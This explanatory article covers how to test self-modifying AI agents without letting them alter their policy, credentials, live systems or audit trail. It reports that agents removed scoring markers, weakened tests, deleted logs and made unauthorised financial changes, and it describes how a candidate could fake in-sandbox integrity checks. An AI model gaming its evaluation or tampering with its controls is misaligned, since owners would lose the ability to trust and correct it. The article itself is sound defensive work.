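# Keeping a Self-Modifying AI Agent's Evaluation from Altering Its Policy, Credentials and Audit Trail

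## Self-modifying agents and what their tests can reach

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, running commands and using the results to choose the next one. Some agents can edit the software they run on. An edit may make the agent better or worse at its job, and may also cause unintended damage. The owner, the person or organisation with final authority over the agent, can usually find out only by running the new version. The difficulty is running it without giving it the chance to change the rules it works under, misuse the owner's passwords, disturb real systems or tamper with the record of its own conduct.

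A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns text. Its behaviour depends on numerical parameters set during training, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Other software, called the harness, stores information between calls, returns it to the model when needed, and turns the model's text into actions. The harness also gives the model tools, instructions and checks. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent at time *t* as a pair, A(t) = (θ(t), Σ(t)), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the harness, which they call the scaffold. They divide Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and they count safety constraints as part of the control logic. On this definition, an agent that can edit its whole harness can edit its own safety constraints.

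The harness makes a large difference to what a model can do. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 40 bug-fixing tasks that had not been used to design the harness. The model solved 2 tasks with a plain 142-line harness. It solved 16 with a harness that another model had revised one part at a time, while processing less than half as much text per task. The useful changes were simple ones, such as shortening old command output and preventing the agent from finishing without having changed any code. The sample is small, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be luck, and gains of this size explain why people want to automate the work of improving harnesses.

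Any agent changes a little as it works, because it accumulates notes and partial plans. Ren and colleagues treat these as temporary state, which the agent normally discards at the end of a task, and reserve "self-improvement" for changes that last. A lasting change can be made to the model's parameters or to the harness. Harness changes are usually faster to make and easier to reverse, and each of the self-modifying agents described below can change its own harness and then run on the changed version. Such a change can improve the agent's skill, and it can also let the agent take new actions in the world by adding a tool.

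### One improvement cycle

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward, so it needs no trial run. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs in practice for a program built around a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with experiment, using a system that builds the changed version, runs it and measures how well it does. This made self-modification practical, but I think it also created the safety problem, because the system has to execute the changed program to test it, which checking a proof would not require.

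The cycle has six steps: propose, build, run, score, accept or reject, and promote. Building a proposed change produces a candidate, a version of the agent not yet accepted for real use. The candidate runs on some tasks, and an evaluator scores the run. The evaluator may consist of tests, scoring code, other models or people. An acceptance test is the rule that accepts or rejects the candidate based on its scores. Promotion makes an accepted candidate the live version, which does real work with real permissions.

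The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a single coding agent with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views files or overwrites them whole. The underlying model, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed. The agent tries to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check each fix. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the problems.

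Every version that can still edit code goes into an archive, and each round begins by drawing a parent from it at random. The chance of drawing a given agent is proportional to a weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of problems the agent solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the problems and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent at 20%. After nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two agents are roughly level. The search thus favours strong agents without exhausting itself on one of them.

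A second model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent. It receives the parent's code, the transcript of a failed attempt, the parent's proposed fix, and the hidden tests with their results. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request, which the parent then carries out on its own code. One such edit made the agent check whether its fix had changed any files other than tests and, if not, try again, up to three attempts in total.

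Scoring happens in stages because it is expensive. Each child first attempts ten problems, which test whether it can still edit code at all. Children that pass attempt 50 more, and a child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the best two in the archive goes on to 200. To enter the archive, a child needs only to compile and still be able to edit code. It does not have to beat its parent, and the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored worse than the one before it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the search reached only 23.0%.

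With the archive, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only 51.3% of the agents that the search produced had kept basic editing ability, and only running the agents revealed which ones had lost it.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an environment walled off from the host computer, with time limits and restricted network access, and promoted none of them to real use. The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The team found no malicious behaviour, though in a side experiment one agent raised its score by removing the markers that the scoring code looked for. The absence of harm is only partly reassuring, because the agents had no customers, money or live systems to harm.

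Later systems vary each step. Some use a separate, stronger model to write the edits. Others have stricter rules for accepting them. Self-Harness, one of the systems that Shah and Kathrotia compare, requires each edit to improve results on the tasks used for the search without worsening them on a second set. Other systems keep several specialised versions and send each incoming task to one of them. A larger change is to run the cycle on an agent already in use. *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a personal agent that proposes changes to its own code for a person to merge. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent that had talked with people over seven channels for 161 days while continuing to rewrite itself.

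Once promotion is a real possibility, a good score must not count as permission to promote. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in its formal model. The choice of an update depends on an estimate of its usefulness and on a separate condition representing the evidence of safety and authorisation required before the update takes effect. Fixing more bugs is evidence that a candidate is useful, but it may not be evidence that the candidate is safe or authorised.

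### What a test run can damage

Four things around the agent need protection. The root policy is the highest set of rules on what any version of the agent may do, including how those rules may change. Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that let software act on other systems. Live external state is the real systems and data outside the agent, such as accounts, repositories, mailboxes and websites. The audit sink stores the record of what the agent did and what people decided about it.

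Damage to the agent's policy, credentials or audit trail is worse than an ordinary bug in its code, which the owner can undo by restoring an earlier copy. Restoring the code does not bring back money that has left an account or make a leaked key secret again. A weakened policy rule also applies to later versions of the agent, and if the audit trail is damaged, the owner may not discover that anything else went wrong.

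Testing is the vulnerable step because it runs unapproved code with whatever permissions the tester gives it. Until then, the candidate is only text. If the tester starts it from the live version's account, in the same folder and with the same keys loaded, it can do everything the live version can. Rejecting the candidate afterwards prevents its promotion but doesn't undo what it did during the test.

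Testers have understandable reasons to give agents broad permissions. Shah and Kathrotia note that keeping the scoring scripts and logs in the agent's own workspace makes the set-up simpler, but they also cite audits in which agents weakened tests or deleted logs that they could write to. Broad permissions can also make a test more realistic, since a tool tested only against an imitation of the outside system may fail on the real one.

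A candidate can be dangerous even if it has no bad intentions and scores well. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) followed three lineages of agents that had evolved under a method called SkillOpt. In all three, unauthorised changes to financial state rose while the agents became more useful on legitimate tasks. Three lineages in a single audit are thin evidence for a general tendency, but they show that unauthorised changes and usefulness can rise together. When that happens, an owner who looks only at task performance sees an improvement.

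In a hypothetical example, an agent maintains a firm's billing software. It holds a repository token that lets it change the firm's code and a payment key that lets it spend up to 100 units in total. A rule requires a person to approve any payment above 20 units, and a log records payments and approvals. Customers have complained that refunds fail whenever the payment provider is slow to respond, so the agent writes a candidate version of itself with a new payment tool, which attempts a payment up to five times if it receives no confirmation.

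Suppose a tester in a hurry runs this candidate in the live version's folder, with the live keys, and asks for a refund of 15 units. The provider makes the payment but confirms it late. The new tool treats the delay as a failure and keeps resending the refund until the customer has received five payments, totaling 75 units. None of the payments needs approval, because each is under 20 units, and the total stays below the key's limit of 100. Running the test this way also exposes the other three protected things.

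| Protected thing | In the billing agent | What a careless test could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root policy | A person approves any payment above 20 units | The candidate raises the threshold to 200 in a shared settings file to get past a failing test, and the live version then reads the new figure |
| Credentials | The repository token and the payment key | The new tool prints its full requests for debugging, and the payment key ends up in a transcript that other people and models read |
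| Live external state | Customers' accounts, the firm's money and its code repository | The repeated refund sends a real customer 75 units instead of 15 |
| Audit sink | The log of payments and approvals | The new tool starts a fresh log file on launch and overwrites the old one, including the record of earlier approvals |

A competent programmer might make any of the faults in the table. The repeated refund is also hard to catch with a less demanding test. If the tester had used a simulated provider that always confirmed immediately, the refund would not have been repeated, and the candidate would have passed with the fault still in it.

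## The separation of authority: who may change, test, approve and record

The careless test of the billing agent went wrong because the candidate could write to things its owner relied on to control it. Designs that avoid this do not let a candidate write, directly or through another process, to anything that decides its acceptance, sets its limits or keeps its record.

Acceptance depends on the tests, the scoring code, the acceptance test and the promotion program. The limits are the root policy, the permission settings and the scope of each credential. The record is the audit sink and the program that writes to it. Shah and Kathrotia apply part of the rule by recommending that developers keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox.

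The rule restricts the candidate's control but still lets it influence the evaluator, because the evaluator has to look at something the candidate produced. Control and influence are easy to tell apart when a program compares the candidate's answer with a stored one, but harder when the evaluator is a language model, because text in the candidate's output can act as an instruction to that model. An owner who uses a model as the evaluator therefore also has to limit what the model can do. Even an arrangement that follows the rule can accept a harmful candidate if the tests are poor.

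### Origins in computer security

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's advice to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access who could run any program, because such a user might alter the operating system that enforced the controls. A candidate under test is in much the same position, even if it isn't malicious, because it runs new code on a machine it has permission to use.

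The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. An authority outside the program decides what is on the list. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the time met none of these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check for most of the operating system's work on the user's behalf, so the operating system was also part of the protection. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse, and attackers had already broken into it several times in security exercises.

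Anderson also doubted that an owner could establish a system's security by hiring people to attack it. If the attackers fail, he argued, the owner still does not know how secure the system is. The same reasoning applies to a candidate that behaves well in a trial run, which is a reason to limit what the candidate can reach instead of relying on its good behaviour.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which bear directly on the division of authority. Least privilege gives every program and user only the permissions the job requires. Separation of privilege requires two keys to unlock a mechanism, held by different programs, organisations or people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. The paper credits this observation to Roger Needham, in a passage reproduced in Shostack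 + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005). For the billing agent, least privilege means that a candidate being tested on refunds does not get the real payment key. Separation of privilege means that promotion requires someone else's approval as well as a good score.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson argued that earlier work had concentrated on keeping secrets, which mattered most to the military, and had neglected the accuracy of data, which mattered more to businesses. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they based their policy on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which are fixed procedures that are the only way to change the data. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* gives the example of a stockroom, where someone who could both enter new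 stock and check it out might adjust both entries to conceal a fraud.

The lecture notes in Purdue University's *Integrity* emphasise that Clark and Wilson's policy covers even authorised users, who must not be able to change data in a way that loses or corrupts assets. The billing agent's repeated refund is an example. A monitor that checked the five payments one at a time would have let them all through, but a well-formed refund procedure would have blocked any repeat of the same refund.

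### Roles and rights

Anderson laid out permissions as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. The table below applies the same layout to a self-modifying agent. It shows one assignment of rights that satisfies the rule, not the configuration of any particular system. The proposer writes the edit, and may be the live version or a separate model. The promoter, a person or a program, carries out promotion, and the auditor checks what happened afterwards.

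| Role | Root policy | Credentials | Live external state | Audit sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Read | None | Read copies of selected data | Read records of past runs |
| Candidate | Read a copy | Use stand-ins that work only in the test | None | None; an outside process records its actions |
| Evaluator | Read | None | None | Read the record of the test and add scores |
| Promoter | Read | Assign existing keys to the new version without seeing them | Install the accepted code and change nothing else | Add the decision |
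| Owner | Read and write | Issue and revoke | Read and write | Read, and add approvals |
| Auditor | Read | Read the list of keys and their uses, but not the keys | Read | Read |

Nobody listed in the table can rewrite old audit entries. This includes the owner, because an intruder using the owner's account could otherwise erase the evidence.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates three operations in its model of an improvement round: generating candidate changes, selecting one, and committing it to the system. These correspond to the proposer, evaluator and promoter. Separating the roles does not require six different people. In a small firm, one person might be owner, promoter and auditor. Nobody would then check that person's decisions, but the candidate would gain no control over its own promotion. But if the candidate's process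 had the promoter's rights, the rule would fail immediately.

If the live version of the agent also proposes the change, a candidate it starts may inherit its real credentials. It is safer for the live version to submit its edit as text, and for a separate process without those credentials to build and run the candidate.

### Chains of permissions

A table of direct rights can be accurate and still omit an indirect route to a protected thing. Suppose the billing firm keeps its 20-unit approval rule in a file that the candidate cannot edit. At each software release, an installation script copies the rule into the live payment service. The candidate can edit this script because it is in the firm's code repository. While tidying up the script, the candidate replaces the copying step with a fixed threshold of 200, a figure left over from a test. The release process runs the edited script at the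 next release, and the live service then allows a payment of 150 without approval.

Neither program exceeded its permissions. The candidate edited a script that it had the right to edit, and the release process changed settings that it had the right to change. To find the problem, the owner has to work out everything that the candidate can write indirectly. Let W₀ be the set of things that it can write itself. Then add to the set step by step:

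W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Wₖ ∪ {y : some process runs, or takes its settings from, an item in Wₖ and can write y}.

The owner repeats the step until nothing new appears. The arrangement follows the rule if the final set contains nothing that determines whether the candidate is accepted, sets its limits or keeps its record. In the example, W₀ includes the installation script. The release process runs the script and can write the live payment settings, so W₁ includes the approval threshold. The arrangement therefore fails after one step.

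The calculation can raise false alarms because it counts a process even when the only thing it takes from a file the candidate can edit is a harmless setting, such as a display colour. A more serious weakness is that it depends on a complete list of processes. People forget about scheduled jobs, and they sometimes paste an agent's text into a settings page by hand. Programming tools belong on the list too. Anderson wanted compilers and linkage editors, which turn source code into a working program, to be free of hidden ways in, or else to have their output checked independently.

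Under what Saltzer and Schroeder call hierarchical control, each authorisation's record is controlled by another authorisation, forming a tree. A candidate that can change any record between a rule and the top of the tree may therefore be able to change the rule.

The firm could break the billing chain by moving the script somewhere the candidate cannot edit it, or by removing the release process's permission to set the threshold. Moving the script, however, would also prevent the agent from repairing faults in it.

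### OurArk: a person controls the merge

Zhao and Zhao built a personal agent, Enoch, on an architecture they call OurArk. They also wrote a program, Genesis, that creates new agents from existing ones. They represent an agent as A = (B, S, R) under a human custodian, H. The body, B, holds the code, prompts, tools, skills, policies and tests. The private state, S, holds credentials, memories, logs and task queues. The reasoner, R, is a language model run by an outside service. The custodian possesses the body and the private state, and decides which changes to the body take effect.

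A change to Enoch may begin with sources such as a user's request, feedback, past work or a skill that another agent has published. Enoch makes the change in a separate working copy of its repository, runs the tests and publishes the result for review. A person then decides whether to merge it into the protected branch, which holds the authoritative version of the code.

Genesis passed all 29 of its tests and Enoch passed all 753. Genesis also created a new agent from Enoch's published code and ran the new agent's inherited tests. Most of these tests used simulated outside services, and none needed a live language model. They are good evidence that the mechanisms run as designed. Zhao and Zhao do not claim that the tests establish long-term reliability, the quality or semantic safety of proposed changes, or the burden on reviewers.

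OurArk separates body from private state mostly by what a new agent inherits, rather than by who may write what. Policies and tests belong to the body, so Enoch could propose a weaker policy and a weaker test in the same change. Credentials and logs are both in the private state. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "modification boundary" for the limit on which components can change, and "control boundary" for the limit on who may propose, approve, carry out, interrupt or revoke a change. OurArk has a wide modification boundary and relies mainly on the merge for control.

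Zhao and Zhao describe the human-controlled merge as their strongest authority boundary. It stops a weakened policy from taking effect until a person accepts it, but it protects only the body. They acknowledge that the executor, which makes the edits, has wider access to files than a production system should allow, so it might reach credentials or logs before a reviewer sees the proposed change. Their records of tasks, changes and ancestry are not tamper-evident, meaning that someone could alter them without leaving a sign, and the checks on protected parts of the code are procedural. OurArk therefore comes close to meeting the rule for acceptance but doesn't yet meet it for record-keeping.

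### L3M: permissions that agents cannot widen

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on permissions. L3M is a harness from Amazon, written in Lean 4, a programming language in which developers can also state theorems about their code and have a computer check the proofs. Its designers follow a strict separation of duties, in which no party that can author an effect may also authorise it. They assume that an attacker has already taken over the model through text it reads, and they try to limit what the model can then do.

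A person writes the root grant, a record of what the agent may do, and the harness stores it where the agent cannot write. When the agent starts, the harness issues a token for each permission in the grant. A network token, for instance, lists the hosts the agent may contact. Every operation on files, processes or the network requires a token, and the model sees only the tools its tokens cover. An agent can create child agents, but the harness refuses any request to give a child permissions beyond its parent's.

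L3M agents can extend themselves by writing new tools, called sealed programs. Each program must declare the kinds of effect it uses, and the type checker rejects one that contacts the network without declaring it. When the program runs, it receives only tokens that its author already holds, so an agent can gain skills without gaining permissions. In the billing example, however, if the grant let the agent send refund requests to the payment provider, a faulty new tool could still send the same refund five times. Eisenach and colleagues accept that a hijacked model can do damage within its grant.

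One partial remedy for chains of permissions is to let an agent edit a Makefile, a file of instructions for building software, but require a person to approve it for use. The approval includes a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact bytes) that covers the Makefile, the files it explicitly includes and the scripts its instructions call. Any later edit to these files cancels the approval. The same method would catch the billing candidate's change to the installation script, if the hash covered that script.

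L3M also has the parts needed to let a model read untrusted text more safely. A program passes the text to a new model that has no access to files or the network, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. The text can then convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits to the agent that acts on the answer, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more. An owner could use the same arrangement for a model that evaluates candidates. This would prevent a candidate's output from exploiting the evaluator's other powers, but would do little to protect the verdict, because a single "yes" is enough for the candidate to be accepted.

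Eisenach and colleagues list seven headline guarantees. Lean has checked a proof of each, but the proofs cover less than a short description might suggest.

| What they proved | What the proof assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | The proof covers the text of the path; the harness checks links to other folders at run time |
| A new child's grant never exceeds its parent's, the root grant bounds all descendants, and no agent grants permissions to itself | The bound on descendants adds each ancestor's own branches and mail rights, and does not cover permissions that a person grants later |
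| The harness issues a token only for a permission in the grant | Checks during the build prevent forged tokens, but there is no proof that forgery is impossible |
| A group of agents cannot spend more than the budget of the agent at its root | The proof covers one batch of loans between agents, and not later loans and repayments |
| A sealed program uses only approved building blocks | The proof covers those that the program names directly, and trusts the software that processes its source code |
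| A tool always goes to review if nobody can undo its effects and no token limits them | This holds under the default review setting, which a person can switch off |
| The harness can restore a file to its contents before a recorded edit | Git, the version-control system, must return the same bytes that it stored |

Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks work together, but no theorem proves this for a whole session. The existing proofs also depend on a trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. L3M's includes the Lean compiler, six small C files, Git and the Linux kernel. The individual checks may be small enough to satisfy Anderson, but the Linux kernel is far larger than the operating system he considered too big to analyse. A person can also grant an agent the "wild" permission, which allows commands outside any sandbox. The agent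 could then rewrite its own grant with one command, and only the review step could prevent it.

These restrictions reduce how much an agent gets done. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems. L3M scored 41.7% with an unreviewed command shell and 27.0% without the shell, when every tool was either reversible or limited by a token. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, scored 59.5% with its permission checks turned off, but L3M was untuned, so comparing the two L3M versions better shows the effect of restriction. Having a second model review the shell commands made no clear difference to success but increased the number of model calls by roughly 85%. Only 2.4% of reviewed commands led to a disagreement that a person would have had to settle.

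If an agent works on L3M's own source code, a change that breaks one of the theorems will not build, but a change that rewrites the theorem into something weaker will. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that someone other than the optimising agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, under a separate grant. The owner therefore has to enforce this separation even when proofs are machine-checked.

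### Evidence for the rule

Pu and colleagues recommend that final approval of changes, the roots of the permission system and the authority to recover from a bad change all lie outside what a candidate can modify. They would let a candidate propose a new safeguard, but not be the only authority that approves it. They infer this advice from the ways researchers have seen systems tamper with their controls, and they say its effectiveness still needs testing, including in later use after the controls have changed. Gong and colleagues propose similar principles, including limits on modification and independent authorisation of updates, but the two surveys cover overlapping literature, so their agreement adds little evidence.

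The argument for the rule is mostly logical. If a candidate can edit the test that judges it, a pass is weak evidence about the candidate. That is a strong reason to follow the rule, but it doesn't show that doing so prevents much harm in practice, or that owners can find every chain of permissions in a real company's systems. To test the rule directly, researchers could plant indirect routes to the policy, the credentials and the log in some candidates, then run the same candidates with and without the separation. They could count how many protected things changed and how many useful candidates the stricter arrangement lost. Neither OurArk's software tests nor the Terminal-Bench runs included this comparison, and Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gains from agents improving themselves inside L3M.

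## Testing a candidate on a copy of the agent's state

A candidate with no rights over policy, credentials or records still needs files to edit, notes to read and programs to run. Testers can supply these in a state copy, which is a separate copy of the agent's files, memory and surroundings. Damage the candidate does there won't affect the original, as long as the copy has no working connection to it.

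### From freezing to destruction

The tester first freezes the live version, because a copy made while it is running can combine data from different times. For example, if the billing agent pays a refund after the tester copies its notes but before the tester copies the database, the copied notes will show the refund as outstanding and the copied database will show it as paid. The candidate may then pay the refund again, and the tester may blame the candidate's code for a fault in the copy.

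*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this problem. It waits for commands and outside calls in progress to finish, holds back new ones, and freezes the sandbox. It then copies the files and running processes, records the agent's place in its sequence of outside calls, and lets the agent continue. Files and memory have to come from the same moment, because a program that keeps its current memory but gets its old files back will act on file contents that no longer exist (Dong, Du and colleagues, *DeltaBox*, 2026).

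The tester then starts the candidate in an isolated process. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent in which every proposer and scorer runs in a fresh sandbox with read-only system files and, by default, no network access. The sandbox never contains the scoring code, the hidden tests or any credentials.

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied most of this procedure to OpenClaw, a large open-source personal agent. MOSS collects conversations in which the agent did badly and has a separate coding agent write a fix. It builds the changed version into an image, a package of files from which it can start identical sandboxes, and starts several short-lived ones. In each, the candidate retries the failed tasks several times because results vary by chance. The sandboxes cannot reach the live agent's files or network and do not receive the folder holding users'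 sessions, memory and credentials. MOSS would promote the same image that it tests, so differences between builds cannot affect the result.

In one round, the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61. MOSS used the same four tasks to find the fault and to measure the repair, so the result shows that the procedure can work from start to finish but gives little evidence about performance on other tasks. The isolation covers only the trial runs. The coding agent that writes the fix runs directly on the host computer, with a command shell and network access, so an owner would have to restrict it separately.

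The state should also stay fixed between tests. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze agents' memories and skills at six points and tested a read-only copy each time, so the agents could not learn from the test. For comparison, they also ran an unevolved version on the same tasks. The owner of the billing agent could make a similar comparison by running the live version in a second, identical copy. *Evo-Bench* (2026) scores snapshots that nobody can alter, so each score belongs to one exact version.

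After the run, the tester should export only the results and the proposed change, preferably as a patch (a list of edits), because copying the whole folder back could also bring in altered settings. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox in which a supervising program diverts the candidate's file changes to a separate place and can apply, discard or keep them after the run. In Ouroboros, a self-rewriting agent described by Razzhigaev and colleagues, child agents work in separate folders and return patches. The parent agent checks each patch's origin, its hash and whether it touches protected files, and only the parent can commit it.

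Finally, the tester stops the copy's processes and deletes its files. This removes any private data in the copy and prevents files or processes left by one candidate from affecting the next test.

### Copy-on-write

Full copies take time and memory, especially when an owner tests many candidates. Copy-on-write reduces both by letting copies share data until one of them changes it.

Computers divide memory into pages, often of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). Suppose the billing agent's surroundings occupy 1,000 pages and the tester wants three copies. With full copies, the total would be 4,000 pages. With copy-on-write, all three start by using the original 1,000 pages, which the system marks as read-only. When a candidate first tries to write to a page, the system duplicates that page and sends the write to the duplicate. If each candidate writes to 20 pages, the total is

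1,000 + 3 × 20 = 1,060 pages.

More generally, *n* copies of a state of *M* pages need M + d₁ + … + dₙ pages, where dᵢ is the number of pages copy *i* has changed. Changing one byte duplicates a whole 4 KiB page, so 20 one-byte changes on different pages use 80 KiB. Once the live version resumes work, its writes also duplicate pages.

The saving depends on how much the copies change. Dong and colleagues found that an average step by agents repairing code changed 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of file data. These changes add up over a long test.

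Copy-on-write keeps the candidate's changes out of the live version, but it doesn't limit what the candidate can read. If one of the 1,000 shared pages contains the payment key, all three candidates can read it. The tester therefore has to remove secrets before the candidate starts.

### Worktrees, containers and virtual machines

A Git worktree is an extra working folder for a repository, with its own branch. It is quick to make and lets several agents edit the same project without overwriting one another's files. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared worktrees with a shared folder in which a manager told the agents not to interfere with one another. Worktrees raised the score from 56.1% to 59.1% on Commit0-Lite, where agents build software libraries, and from 55.5% to 63.3% on PaperBench, where they reproduce research papers. These agents were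 cooperating, so the results apply to accidental collisions, not to attempts to leave the folder.

A worktree separates code but not running programs. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that agents in different worktrees still share databases, external services and network ports unless someone separates those too. Two billing candidates in different worktrees could therefore change the same customer's record.

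Worktrees can also share permissions. Claude Code blocks most attempts to edit the main folder from a worktree. But according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a person in a worktree tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, it saves that approval in the main folder's settings. The approval then applies in every worktree of the repository, except on Windows and in some other set-ups. An approval given during a test could therefore let the live version run the same command without asking.

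A container gives a group of programs its own view of files and processes, while using the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that containers start faster and use fewer resources. But a flaw in the shared kernel may let a candidate escape the container. The times in the table come from the comparison by Dong and colleagues.

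| Method | What each candidate gets separately | What it still shares | Time to save a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Working files and a branch | Repository history and settings, running programs, databases, network | 0.1–1 second, files only |
| Container (Docker) | Files and a view of processes, and usually of the network | The host's kernel, and any folder the tester connects | 0.05–10 seconds, files only |
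| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | Files, processes and a kernel | The hardware, the virtualisation software, and any folder or network the tester connects | 0.2–2 seconds, memory and processes; the disk needs its own copy |

A worktree is therefore a reasonable place to write a candidate but a poor place to run one. Whether a container is enough depends on how much the owner trusts the host's kernel to contain the candidate's code. One carelessly shared folder can undo the separation that a container or virtual machine provides.

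### Copying running programs

A candidate has new code, so the tester usually has to start it from scratch. But restarting the programs around it for every candidate can take longer than the tests, because a database or design tool may take minutes to load its data.

Copying a running program is harder than copying a file, which stays unchanged until something writes to it. The copy has to match the program's memory, open files, network connections and, often, several threads (sequences of instructions that run at the same time), as well as any other processes it depends on. Linux has a fast operation called fork() that makes a copy-on-write duplicate of a process, but the duplicate keeps only the thread that requested it, so a complex program may crash or hang. The tool CRIU can save a whole group of processes with their threads and open files, but it writes all their memory to disk, and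 each restored copy then takes up the full amount of memory.

In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a container system from NVIDIA that copies running programs without writing their memory to disk. They built it on gVisor, which handles requests that sandboxed software would otherwise send to the host's kernel. gVisor keeps its own records of the sandbox's threads, files and connections. TimeTravelContainer duplicates those records and shares memory pages between the original and the copy by copy-on-write. It does not need administrator rights or a modified kernel.

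In tests with chip-design software, TimeTravelContainer made a usable copy of a session of one tool, Innovus, in 1.03 seconds for a smaller design, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving and reloading the session. For a larger design, it took 3.01 seconds instead of 185.7. Six copies of the larger session needed 72% less memory than full copies at first, but only 34% less after each copy had done some work (40.9 GB instead of 62.4 GB). With two copies, the saving after they had done some work was 24%, below the 31–72% range in the paper's abstract.

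A second experiment is closer to candidate testing. The system prepared another tool, KLayout, once and then copied it for each proposed repair to a chip layout. For the largest design, ten rounds took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7. For small designs, which load quickly, the time roughly halved. All the experiments replayed fixed work without a language model, so they do not show how much faster a complete agent would be. They measured speed and memory use but did not test resistance to a program that tries to escape.

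A sandbox cannot copy the service at the other end of a network connection. Planarian, by Guo and colleagues, gives a copied sandbox its own branch of an outside database if the database supports branching. Otherwise, it cuts the copy off from that service so that the copy cannot interfere with the original's work.

### Why checks belong outside the copy

Suppose the tester runs a program inside the copy to compute the hash of the billing candidate's tests and confirm that the candidate has not altered them. If the candidate controls the copy, it can replace that program with one that always prints the expected hash. It can also replace a second program added to the copy to check the first.

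In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe facing this problem while training a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The training used 147 environments, which supplied tasks and scored the results automatically. During the run, the researchers merged 305 fixes into 114 of the environments' code repositories for problems including leaked answers and faulty grading. In their threat model, they assume that agents will use any capability the environment gives them. Because the agents had administrator access inside a gVisor sandbox and could rewrite almost any file there, the researchers decided to trust nothing inside it. They trust only gVisor, the server that runs the environment, and outside services such as the network filter.

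Correct answers should stay on the outside server, and hidden tests should enter the sandbox only for grading. If a task requires a program written from scratch, the server should examine the program's source and build before running it. The server should also compare important files with a list made at the start, and repeat the comparison after grading. Network limits should be enforced outside the sandbox, where the agents cannot change them.

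The file comparison isn't fully independent of the sandbox, because the server examines a list produced by tools inside it. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated changes to several of these tools could conceal tampering. They had not seen this happen, and they keep a command log outside the sandbox that would help them find it. A supervising program that records file changes from outside the sandbox, as in *Sandlock*, would rely less on these tools.

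The researchers rejected building and grading everything on the outside server, because that would put code written by the agents next to the answers. They also decided against stopping the grading whenever an inner barrier failed, since an agent could then disable the barrier and end the session without a grade. That is a serious problem in training, where a missing grade may be better for the agent than a low one. It matters less when an owner is deciding on promotion, because the owner can reject any candidate whose test did not finish.

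### Two isolation faults in Ouroboros

Isolation can also fail without any attempt to defeat it. Razzhigaev and colleagues report two such faults in the test set-ups for Ouroboros.

One fault affected runs of GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and work with files. The runs inherited the operator's home directory, which holds personal files and settings, so the agent could leave files on the operator's real desktop when it retried a task. Later test programs gave each run a separate root folder for user files and copied attachments into a prepared area. This corrected the observed fault, but Razzhigaev and colleagues say that complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox than rules about folder paths. A program that ignores the assigned path may still be able to open the real home directory.

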